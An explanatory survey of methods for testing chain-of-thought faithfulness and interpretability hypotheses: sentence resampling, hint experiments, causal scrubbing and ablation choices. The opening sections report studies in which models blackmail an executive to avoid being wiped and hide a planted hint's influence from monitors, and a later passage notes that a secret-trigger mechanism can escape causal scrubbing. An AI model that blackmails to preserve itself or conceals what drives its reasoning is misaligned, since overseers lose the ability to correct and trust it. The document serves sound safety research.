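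1. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and have the model write 100 continuations.
2. Select the continuations that begin with a sentence $T_i$ whose meaning differs from that of $S_i$. A second model measures the similarity.
3. Have a judge model sort the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. Compare these outcomes with those that follow when $S_i$ stays in the trace.

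With $A$ as the outcome, the score is

$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big].$$

Here $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, is zero when the two distributions are the same and increases as they become more different.

Removing a sentence once may achieve little, because the model can express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues also measure resilience for this reason. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea disappears. A stricter importance score, "counterfactual++", uses only continuations in which the idea never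 returns.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. With only two outcomes, each near 50% probability, this would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. A rate estimated from 100 continuations has a margin of error of about ten points, so the finding relies on averages over many sentences.

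Sentences that formed a plan had higher scores, but this result is harder to interpret. A continuation that never again mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail. Selecting such continuations therefore partly selects the outcome that the score is supposed to explain. The original importance score, which doesn't select on later text, was fairly similar for all kinds of sentence.

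The low score for self-preservation does not have this problem. The models went on to blackmail about as often when they never returned to the subject. The labelling rules also make the result more convincing, because the self-preservation category included plans that emphasised survival, and this should have raised its score.

A reader should therefore not treat "My primary goal is survival" as the cause of the blackmail that follows it. Macar and colleagues suggest that such sentences are more like rationalisations after the fact. Training a model to stop writing them would probably leave much of the behaviour unchanged.

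The experiment does not rule out a self-preservation motive that the model never writes down. Resampling changes the text after the cut but not the prompt, which describes the planned wipe and tells the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models. They still consider it suggestive, because models often need to write out their goals when they reason about complex situations.

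A sentence with no causal effect can still be a useful warning if models write it more often before they misbehave. The importance score doesn't measure this, and the analysis included only traces that had ended in blackmail.

### Inserted and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with the older practice of inserting outside text. They added sentences that might deter blackmail or whistleblowing, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many candidates from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

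The effects of off-policy sentences on the final outcome clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. Macar and colleagues also checked the text just around each insertion and recorded how often the sentence had no effect on the model's immediate plan:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
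|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models were more likely to respond to resampled sentences, but often only by acknowledging them. Resampled sentences changed the plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for sentences from the other sources.

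On maths problems the order reversed, and resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. But on a scale from 0 to 5, resampled sentences had the largest average effect on maths too, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the other methods. So the better method for maths depends on which score the tester uses.

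### The case for resampling

Resampling estimates what a model would have done if it had written something else that it was likely to write at that point, so it suits anyone who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour. But the larger effects in the blackmail experiment do not by themselves show that resampling is more accurate, since incoherent text can also produce large effects. Swaroop and colleagues discard edits that lower the log-probability of the answer by more than 8, a factor of about 3,000 in probability, because the resulting text is usually incoherent.

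A language model's probabilities for what comes next depend on the tokens it receives, not on who wrote them. A handwritten sentence therefore has the same effect as an identical resampled one at the same point in the reasoning. Handwritten edits and resampling can differ only in which sentences they insert.

The examples in *Thought Branches* suggest one reason why handwritten and resampled sentences differ in effect. One handwritten expression of doubt is "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", follows a guess that someone else might have the executive's passcode. The resampled sentence rejects that particular idea, while the handwritten one expresses only general uncertainty. Resampled sentences may therefore have larger effects because they fit the context or because they carry extra content, and the similarity measure that matches sentences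 by meaning is too coarse to separate these explanations.

A tester who uses resampling must also choose what to compare a sentence against. Suppose a model writes a threatening sentence 90% of the time and then commits blackmail in 80% of cases. The other 10% of the time, it writes a cautious sentence and then commits blackmail in 20% of cases. The overall blackmail rate is 74%. The threatening sentence raises the rate by 6 percentage points compared with letting the model write freely, but by 60 points compared with only those continuations that begin differently. Macar and colleagues use the second comparison for blackmail and the first in a separate study of how a model evaluates job applicants.

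Resampling can miss sentences that the model rarely writes. If a model would write an ethical objection at a given point only once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 100 samples has a 99% chance of containing none. Resampling then can't show whether the objection would have stopped the blackmail. Some tests also need text from outside the model. A faulty tool or an attacker can insert text into a model's reasoning, and a test of that risk should use the kind of text they would insert.

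### Influences that the text omits

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study planted hints. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times.

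The more of the chain of thought Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The text thus carried the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, which they call "nudged reasoning". A monitor looking for a single false statement could miss this influence because it is spread across many small choices. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint.

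In the study of job applicants, stereotypically Black female and White male names led to different decisions on the same CV. Differences in the kinds of sentences that appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of this effect. The estimate comes from a regression on eight CVs, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of them.

Measuring disclosure requires deciding whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Young applied three classifiers to 10,276 chains from 12 open models, all from cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer. A list of text patterns classified 74.4% of the chains as faithful. The same list with a panel of language models as backup gave 82.6%, and a separate Claude Sonnet 4 judge gave 69.7%. The perturbation and the model outputs were the same for all three classifiers, so the differences came entirely from the measure of behaviour.

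For hints that appealed to the user's opinion or a similar social cue, the pattern list with its backup panel gave 97.3% and the Claude judge gave 53.9%. A chain could satisfy the pattern list by mentioning the hint, while the Claude judge checked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer. The choice of method also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the pattern list and backup panel, and seventh with the Claude judge.

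### Disagreement among faithfulness measures

Resck and colleagues tested whether models rely more on their reasoning in languages with less training text. In October 2026, they reported results for four open models answering the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Let $z$ be the probability of the model's original answer and $z'$ its probability after an edit to the reasoning. They used three measures of reliance: the drop in probability $z-z'$, the drop in log probability $\ln z-\ln z'$, and whether a different answer became the most likely. If an edit lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.60, the first two measures are 0.39 and 0.50, and the original answer is still the most likely.

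The table shows how the logarithmic measure changes with each tenfold increase in the amount of text available in a language. A negative number means more reliance in languages with less text.

| Intervention | Knowledge questions | Maths and logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Filler | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Added mistake | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | −0.22 | −0.03 |

On knowledge questions, three interventions gave a statistically significant trend towards more reliance in languages with less text, though the trend for filler was significant only with the logarithmic measure. Truncation did not give a significant trend in this direction, and on maths and logic questions it gave a significant trend in the opposite direction.

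Resck and colleagues found better support for their main claim, that the trend is stronger for knowledge questions than for maths and logic. The difference was in the predicted direction in 11 of 12 combinations of intervention and measure, and significant in seven. They suggest that models can recall more answers in languages with more text, so the answers depend less often on the models' reasoning. However, the models produced usable reasoning and answers for 97% of questions in English and only 35% in Yoruba, so the Yoruba results may come from an unrepresentative subset of questions.

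The paraphrase results could also support the opposite conclusion. Both paraphrases and added mistakes changed more answers to knowledge questions in languages with less text. Lanham and colleagues interpret a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness if a mistake caused it, but of unfaithfulness if a paraphrase did. Reasoning in these languages would therefore be more faithful by one test and less faithful by the other. Resck and colleagues avoid this contradiction by treating their paraphrases as another form of damage, because the paraphrases changed the text considerably.

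In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) try to keep outside edits from being too unpredictable to the tested model. They discard a corrupted step if the result's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model, is too high. For logic problems, the limit is 3.5 times the original's perplexity. They then delete the later steps and measure the percentage loss in the model's preference for the correct answer. On a set of logic problems, the average loss was 84.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and −52.5% for Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the problems. The negative score means that Gemma's preference for the correct answer grew after the edit. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation. But their edit both corrupts a step and shortens the chain, so it is unclear from the score alone which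 change strengthened the preference.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) define faithfulness differently in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. They map which earlier steps logically support each later step, then measure how much the model relies on anything else in the chain. If deleting an irrelevant remark changes the answer, they would count that reliance as unfaithful because the remark gave no logical support, whereas a reliance test would treat it as evidence of faithfulness because the text affected the answer.

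Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* that there is no gold standard to settle such disagreements. With Llama-3.1-8B on one set of logic questions, they obtained average scores of 0.65 for truncation, 0.65 for filler, 0.40 for added mistakes and −0.04 for paraphrases. Their own measure, which removes internal features shared by direct answers and answers with reasoning, correlated only weakly with these text-based scores, at about 0.10. They expected this because the tests examine different aspects of faithfulness, but a poor measure would also correlate weakly with the others.

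*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recommends using the measures together, after finding that text edits and edits to a model's stored knowledge capture related but different properties. Measures that agree can still be wrong, because they can share a weakness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) warns that measures based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence can mislead when a model is almost certain of its answer. Researchers can check a measure by creating a hidden influence and seeing whether the score changes, as Liu and colleagues did. A change shows that the measure can detect that kind of influence, but a model's own hidden influences may be different.

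## Causal scrubbing: resampling set by a hypothesis

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether the answer depends on the text, but not what the network computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the network's internal parts to try to find that out. They might claim, for example, that one part checks a property of the input and passes the result to a second part, and that the other parts are irrelevant. They can test this claim by replacing activations and seeing whether the behaviour persists, but first they have to choose the replacements.

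In causal scrubbing, the hypothesis being tested determines which activations can replace each other. If the hypothesis is that part of a model only checks whether a number is greater than 3, that part's activation for the number 8 should work equally well when the number is 5. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced the method in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes an algorithm that makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run.

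### How the algorithm chooses the swaps

The tester first describes the network as a graph of connected computations. A second, simpler graph, called the interpretation, contains the features that the network supposedly computes. The tester then matches each feature to a part of the network. Any part without a match counts as unimportant.

In one of Redwood Research's examples, each input consists of three numbers and a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D combines the two checks, and neither part C nor the third number matters. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass the first check, so the tester can run the network on one and take A's activation from the other. C's activation can come from any input.

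The full algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. For each important part that feeds the output, draw a new input at random from those that match the reference input on that part's feature.
3. For the unimportant parts that feed the output, draw one input from the whole dataset and record their activations on it.
4. Use each new input from step 2 as the reference for its part, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever feeds that part, until you reach the network's input.
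5. Compute the output from these replacements and score it against the original reference input's label. Average the scores over many reference inputs.

If one part of the network feeds several others, causal scrubbing samples a separate input for each path. Testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about one small network meant combining as many as 51 inputs in a single run.

The tester only needs to know which inputs a part should treat alike, not how the part encodes its feature. All the replacement activations come from real inputs, whereas the common alternatives, zeros and averages, can put a network into states it never normally reaches.

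### The share of loss recovered

The loss is a number that measures how bad a network's predictions are. Let $L_{\text{model}}$ be the original network's average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ the average loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ the average loss when the labels are in random order. The share of loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}-L_{\text{model}}}.$$

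The percentage of loss recovered is 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged and 0% if they make the network no better than one with shuffled labels. It can be negative or exceed 100%. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues warn in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, the project's longer write-up, that it is not very meaningful as a fraction.

Redwood Research first tested the method on a small network that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The network's attention heads move information between positions in the text. The hypothesis was that two of these heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes before its partner.

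| Hypothesis about the bracket network | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads check | 93% |
| The same, plus how the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score fell as the hypothesis became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis allows more swaps. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways.

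These percentages also overstate how well the hypotheses explain the network. The network is very confident, so shuffling the labels raises its loss from 0.0003 to 4.30. Since 26% of the strings were balanced, a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, and so would recover 87%. The full hypothesis did worse, with a loss of 1.22. It still captured something about the network, since the scrubbed version classified 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

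The second test concerned induction, a simple form of copying in which a model that has seen "A B" predicts "B" after a later "A". The usual explanation for a two-layer language model is that a first-layer attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A second-layer head then finds a token whose predecessor matches the current token and copies it. This explanation recovered only 35% of the loss.

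Redwood Research then let the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output at the current position. They also added a special case for three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. The low first score showed that induction in this model was more complicated than the textbook account.

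Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later regretted thinking that the team knew how to interpret such scores. In comments on the original post, Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding adversarial examples. Shlegeris also said that the team stopped working on interpretability because the scores were disappointing.

### The dataset, the groups and the joint draws

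Causal scrubbing uses the dataset as both the base distribution and the source of every replacement. Chan and colleagues point out that the choice of dataset determines which kinds of induction a hypothesis has to explain. Induction heads also respond to tokens that are similar to earlier ones, and a dataset containing only exact repeats would not test an explanation of that behaviour.

A narrow dataset can also hide parts of a network that matter. Variengien, while at Redwood Research, tested a proposed circuit for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The replacement inputs used the same sentence template with random names. If a part of the network only recognises the template, its activation is the same for every replacement, so the test can't show whether the behaviour depends on that part.

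The hypothesis then divides the dataset into groups of inputs that each part of the network should treat alike. Larger groups allow more swaps and make the test harder to pass. A tester could instead propose a hypothesis that matches every part of the network and treats no two inputs as alike. The algorithm would then have no swaps to make, so the hypothesis would recover 100% of the loss for any network.

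The tester must also decide whether to take the activations of unimportant parts from the same input or from different ones. Suppose unimportant parts R and S feed one important part, and unimportant parts X and Y feed another. The tester could take all four activations from one input, use one input for R and S and another for X and Y, or use four different inputs. Chan and colleagues consider all three options reasonable and say that they test "subtly different hypotheses".

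For example, suppose R and S each output +1 or −1 and always have opposite signs, so their sum is zero. If both activations come from the same input, the sum stays zero. If they come from different inputs, the sum is +2 or −2 half the time, which could disrupt the next part. Both the joint and separate draws test whether the pair carries relevant information about the input, but the separate draw also tests whether the network relies on the two parts cancelling out.

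By default, the algorithm uses one replacement input for all the unimportant parts that feed the same important part. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* instead uses a single replacement input for everything unimportant in the network. If a separate input were drawn for each unimportant part, the result would depend on how the tester divides the network. A layer of eight heads would get one draw if the graph shows it as a single part and eight if it shows the heads individually.

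### The maximum-entropy theorem

Chan and colleagues prove that, once the tester has made these choices, the algorithm's draws follow a unique distribution with a simple description. If we split the network into separate paths from input to output, it takes $n$ copies of the input. These copies are identical in an ordinary run, but a scrubbed run replaces them with a list $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ drawn from a distribution $\tilde D$.

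Under causal scrubbing, each node of the interpretation receives the same combinations of features, with the same frequencies, as in ordinary runs. Suppose 30% of the inputs in the dataset pass some check. The reference input then passes 30% of the time, and the algorithm replaces it with another input that gives the same result, so the replacement also passes 30% of the time. Because the replacement is drawn uniformly from the inputs that give that result, it has the same distribution as the dataset, and the argument applies again at the next step back.

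Many distributions over lists meet this condition, including the ordinary one in which all the copies are identical. The theorem states that $\tilde D$ is the one with the highest entropy,

$$H(\tilde D)=-\sum_{(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\tilde D(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\ln\tilde D(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability.

The proof works backwards from the output, one node at a time. Let $v$ be the features entering a node, $w$ the feature it outputs, and $z$ the features on the other branches that the proof has reached. Since $v$ determines $w$,

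$$H(v,z)=H(v)+H(w,z)-H(w)-I(v;z\mid w).$$

The last term measures how much information $v$ and $z$ share once $w$ is known. The condition on frequencies fixes $H(v)$ and $H(w)$, and the previous step made $H(w,z)$ as large as possible. The last term can't be negative, and it is zero in causal scrubbing because the algorithm uses only $w$ to draw a new input for that node. The total is therefore as large as it can be.

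Setting the resampling by a hypothesis justifies part of the choice of distribution. For a given dataset and a fully specified hypothesis, the draws keep the relationships that the hypothesis requires and add no others. The tester doesn't have to pick a noise level, and two testers with the same dataset and hypothesis will run the same test.

The theorem does not help with choosing the dataset, the features or the division of the network into parts. It guarantees natural combinations only for the features in the interpretation, so the activations themselves can still occur in combinations that no real input produces.

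The most varied swaps are also not the most damaging ones. In the discussion below *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a 2023 post that tests the method on small artificial programs, Shlegeris noted that a tester could instead use whichever permitted swaps make the hypothesis look worst. The maximum-entropy argument supports a particular average-case test, so a tester who wants a worst-case result needs a different test.

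### Two bits that always match

A small example shows how much the theorem leaves open. Suppose each input has two bits, and half the inputs in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The network computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, which is always the correct answer. The hypothesis is that only $x_1$ matters, so the tester keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$.

| Reference input | Correct answer | Errors when $x_2$ comes from any input | Errors when $x_2$ comes from an input with the same $x_1$ |
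|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | 0% |

Shuffling the labels would make half the answers wrong, so with the error rate as the loss, the hypothesis recovers 50% of the loss under independent draws and 100% under conditional draws.

The independent draw runs the network on (1, 0), which never occurs in the data, and reveals that the network reads $x_2$. A network that returned $x_1$ would pass both tests. The conditional draw shows that $x_1$ is enough to predict the network's answer on this dataset, but it can't distinguish these two networks, and neither can conditional Shapley values.

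The standard algorithm draws $x_2$ independently, because a tester who calls $x_2$ unimportant allows its replacement to come from any input. But the tester could instead claim that both input wires carry the value of $x_1$. Any replacement for $x_2$ must then come from an input with the same $x_1$, and the error rate is zero. Each draw has the maximum entropy its hypothesis allows, which is two bits for the first and one bit for the second. The theorem therefore can't determine which hypothesis the tester should have meant by "only $x_1$ matters".

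The revised claim also passes, even though the second wire carries $x_2$. Redwood Research lists this as a general limitation. If two features always match in the dataset, they divide it into the same groups, so causal scrubbing can't detect that a tester has confused them.

### False hypotheses that pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial programs because their workings are known exactly. One test covered all 24 hypotheses about the fixed order in which a program added four digits. The correct hypothesis had a loss of zero, and the loss rose as hypotheses got more of the order wrong. However, other examples in the post show false hypotheses that pass the test.

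In one example, the correct answer is the sum of a list whose last number is either +1 or −1. The program always returns the sum plus 2, so its error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. When causal scrubbing replaces that number, the error stays at 2 half the time, falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

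The post recommends looking at the loss on each input instead of the average. In this example, that would show a change of 2 in half the runs. The choice of loss matters too, since the average squared error would have risen from 4 to 6. Such cancellation is more likely when the network already performs badly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some of its answers.

Chan and colleagues used the average because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a test that compares individual outputs would require the hypothesis to explain the noise as well. In the discussion of the 2023 post, one reader replied that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset could still determine how the network performs on another. The objection seems right if the explanation is meant to support a safety claim about new inputs, although the average may be adequate for explaining performance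 on a fixed dataset.

Redwood Research describes two other ways for an incomplete hypothesis to score too well. A network may have a rule of thumb and a separate part that suppresses the rule when it doesn't apply. If the dataset contains only cases where the rule works, the suppressing part only hurts performance. A hypothesis that leaves that part out scores no worse and may even overstate how much the rule contributes.

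Separate draws can also reduce harmful noise. Suppose two unimportant parts each add an error of +1 or −1, and the two errors always have the same sign. Their combined error is then always +2 or −2. If the algorithm draws the parts separately, the errors cancel half the time, and the scrubbed network can do better than the real one.

As a remedy, the team proposes an adversary who adds detail to a hypothesis wherever this changes the score most. In the sum example, the adversary could specify how the last number affects the error. But the team did not know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* adds that a worst-case score would avoid the failures in its main examples but would probably be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

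### Inputs outside the dataset

Causal scrubbing can only swap between inputs that are in the dataset. If a hypothesis depends on a first name at three exact positions in a text and a surname at three others, probably only one text in a large collection fits. The algorithm then has nothing to swap it with, and that part of the hypothesis goes untested. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because the standard method requires an exact match. The team tried a version that also allows approximate matches, but it requires the tester to specify how likely each swap should be.

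The test also can't reveal a mechanism that no input in the dataset activates. Suppose a network behaves normally unless a prompt contains a secret phrase that appears nowhere in the dataset. A hypothesis that leaves out the mechanism for detecting the phrase could still recover 100% of the loss.

Even a correct hypothesis may be too general to establish how a model behaves outside the dataset. If the hypothesis is that some part of the model sorts a list, causal scrubbing doesn't test which sorting method that part uses. Methods that give the same results on the dataset may give different results on other inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it". Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps narrows the possible implementations, but the test still covers only the chosen data.

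### Causal scrubbing in causal abstraction theory

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple model faithfully simplifies a complicated one. Roughly, an intervention on the complicated model should have the same effect as the matching intervention on the simple one. A common test is the interchange intervention, which gives part of a network the value it would have on another input.

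Causal scrubbing has been classified as a form of ablation. It uses the hypothesis's simplified model of the network only to choose replacement inputs, and never intervenes on that model. The test therefore checks that behaviour survives changes that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis, but not that changes that should matter have the predicted effect. A hypothesis can pass even if it gives an elaborate role to a part the network ignores, because replacing that part's activation never changes the output.

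A reader of the original post suggested adding interventions that ought to change the behaviour. The reply was that these might take the network too far from its normal operation, so a correct hypothesis could fail. However, claiming that a part of the network carries $x_1$ implies that changing its value should change the output in a particular way. Interchange interventions can test that prediction, but they may create unnatural combinations of activations.

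Geiger and colleagues' formula for approximate faithfulness shows which choices go into the loss-recovered score. The formula takes a distribution over inputs and interventions, a measure of how similar two outputs are, and a statistic that combines the results. Causal scrubbing uses its own draws for the distribution and an average for the statistic.

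## Circuit scores under zero, mean, resampled and optimised replacement

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes. Many interpretability studies claim only that a small set of parts and connections (a circuit) is enough to carry out a task. To test a circuit, researchers run it as usual, replace the signals from the rest of the network (ablation), and compare the output with the intact network's.

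As with a removed pixel, something has to fill the gap that each outside part leaves. Let $M(x)$ be the intact network's output on input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ its output when the parts outside the circuit send the signals $a$ instead of their own. The damage is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim r}\big[\ell(M_a(x),M(x))\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how much the two outputs differ, often by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The replacement rule $r$ is the perturbation distribution.

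### Four ways to fill the gap

The replacement determines how much of the task the circuit has to do alone. To complete "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben handed a letter to" with "Anna", for example, a language model has to determine that a name comes next, and then which name. Zero replacement sets every signal from outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to do both.

Mean replacement swaps a part's signal for its average over a reference set. If every reference prompt has the same form but different names, the average still indicates that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, mean and resampled values in general delete the information that varies across the reference set and keep whatever is constant.

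Resampling takes the signals from another input. It also keeps what is constant across inputs, but it adds information about the wrong names, and the circuit has to succeed despite this. Optimised replacement uses the fixed signal that does the least damage, so it measures how well the network could do if the parts outside the circuit carried no information about the specific input.

To see how far circuit scores can differ under the four replacements, suppose a part outside the circuit sends 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the network outputs the square of that signal.

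| Replacement | Value sent | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 41 |
| Mean | 2 | 17 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3, at random | 32 |
| Optimised | About 2.24 | 16 |

All four replacements remove all information about the input from the part's output. If the part always output 3, zero replacement would give an error of 81 and the other three would give no error.

### The dispute over zero and mean values

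One of Redwood Research's three reasons for preferring resampling was that zeros and averages can be unrealistic values. For example, if a part's signals lie on a ring, their average lies in the empty middle.

The second objection is that the network's response to such a value can raise or lower the score. Suppose a part is irrelevant on some dataset, but replacing its signal with the average happens to make the network's outputs larger. The replacement makes the part look useful if the outputs on this dataset are usually too high, and improves the outputs if they are usually too low.

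The third objection is that a constant removes variation that the network may rely on. The team's example is a network with three modules, trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2. When dropout switches off module 2, the network uses module 3 instead and does almost as well. If module 2's average signal is zero, zero and mean replacement both have the same effect as dropout, so the network switches to module 3 and module 2 appears irrelevant. A resampled signal doesn't trigger this switch, so the network uses the wrong information from module 2 and performs worse.

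Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI defend mean replacement in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average over the training data. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with a similar training loss.

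Gao and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that replacing parts of the network with unrealistic values matters only if the circuit depends on those parts, and that it should then hurt performance much more often than help. They accept that the effects may be unpredictable, but expect them to make a model look less interpretable on average. To address the third objection, they replaced the circuit instead and left the rest of the network alone, and performance collapsed.

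The reverse test would not catch the error in the three-module example. A circuit made of modules 1 and 3 works when module 2 is set to its average. Removing modules 1 and 3 also ruins performance, because the network needs module 1, so the circuit would pass both tests even though the network normally uses module 2 instead of module 3. Gao and colleagues say only that their check reduces the risk.

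Gao and colleagues also object to resampling between matched prompts. In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. If the replacement signals come from the other prompt in the pair, the name survives, so a circuit can score well without the parts that copy the name to where the model uses it. Replacing signals with their average over the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, they found it much easier to get good scores with matched prompts, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

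This objection applies to matched pairs but not to resampling from the whole training distribution, which would usually remove the name too. Causal scrubbing uses this broader resampling for parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis being tested, and Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean replacement. Resampling can therefore be an easier or a harder test than mean replacement, depending on which inputs supply the replacement signals. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits do not meet causal scrubbing's standard, and that full confidence would require some version of it.

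### One circuit under many tests

The best-studied circuit in a language model is the one that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, is thought to use for sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. Researchers call the task indirect object identification. The score compares the model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, for the right name and the wrong one:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{right minus wrong, circuit only}}{\text{right minus wrong, intact model}}\times 100\%.$$

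A score of 100% means that the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the intact model does. A higher score means stronger separation, and a negative score means that the circuit ranks the wrong name higher. The study that proposed the circuit reported 87%, using mean replacement with a reference set of the same sentences but with three unrelated names.

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

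| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace individual connections instead of whole parts | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled signals instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over a larger reference set | Higher |
| Average the percentages from each prompt | Substantially higher |

The original study defined the circuit by its connections but tested it by replacing whole parts, which changes what every later part receives from them. Replacing a connection changes the input to only one later part. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections at the specified positions, the test that best matches the original claim, the median score was well over 100%.

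The effect of the reference set is consistent with the gap between mean and resampled replacement. An average over one prompt is a resampled signal, and adding prompts gradually removes the details of any particular one. The gap was statistically significant for replacing whole components but not for replacing connections.

The last row concerns only how the score is averaged across prompts. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Summing each set before dividing gives 5/5, or 100%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

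Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model on average but differed from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The replacement can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a tiny network. One such network outputs, at each position in a text, the share of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one of its connections only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero replacement, which deletes the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

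An earlier benchmark tested three automated search methods, all based on resampling, against the circuit that zero replacement requires, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and tested all three against the circuit that resampling requires. All three recovered it perfectly. The researchers conclude that a set of prompts does not define a best circuit until the tester also specifies the replacement.

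### Optimal ablation

In 2024, Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a principled way to choose the replacement. Their method uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(M_a(x),M(x))\big],$$

which does the least damage on average over the task. In practice, they start from the average signal and improve it by gradient descent, so the result is an approximation.

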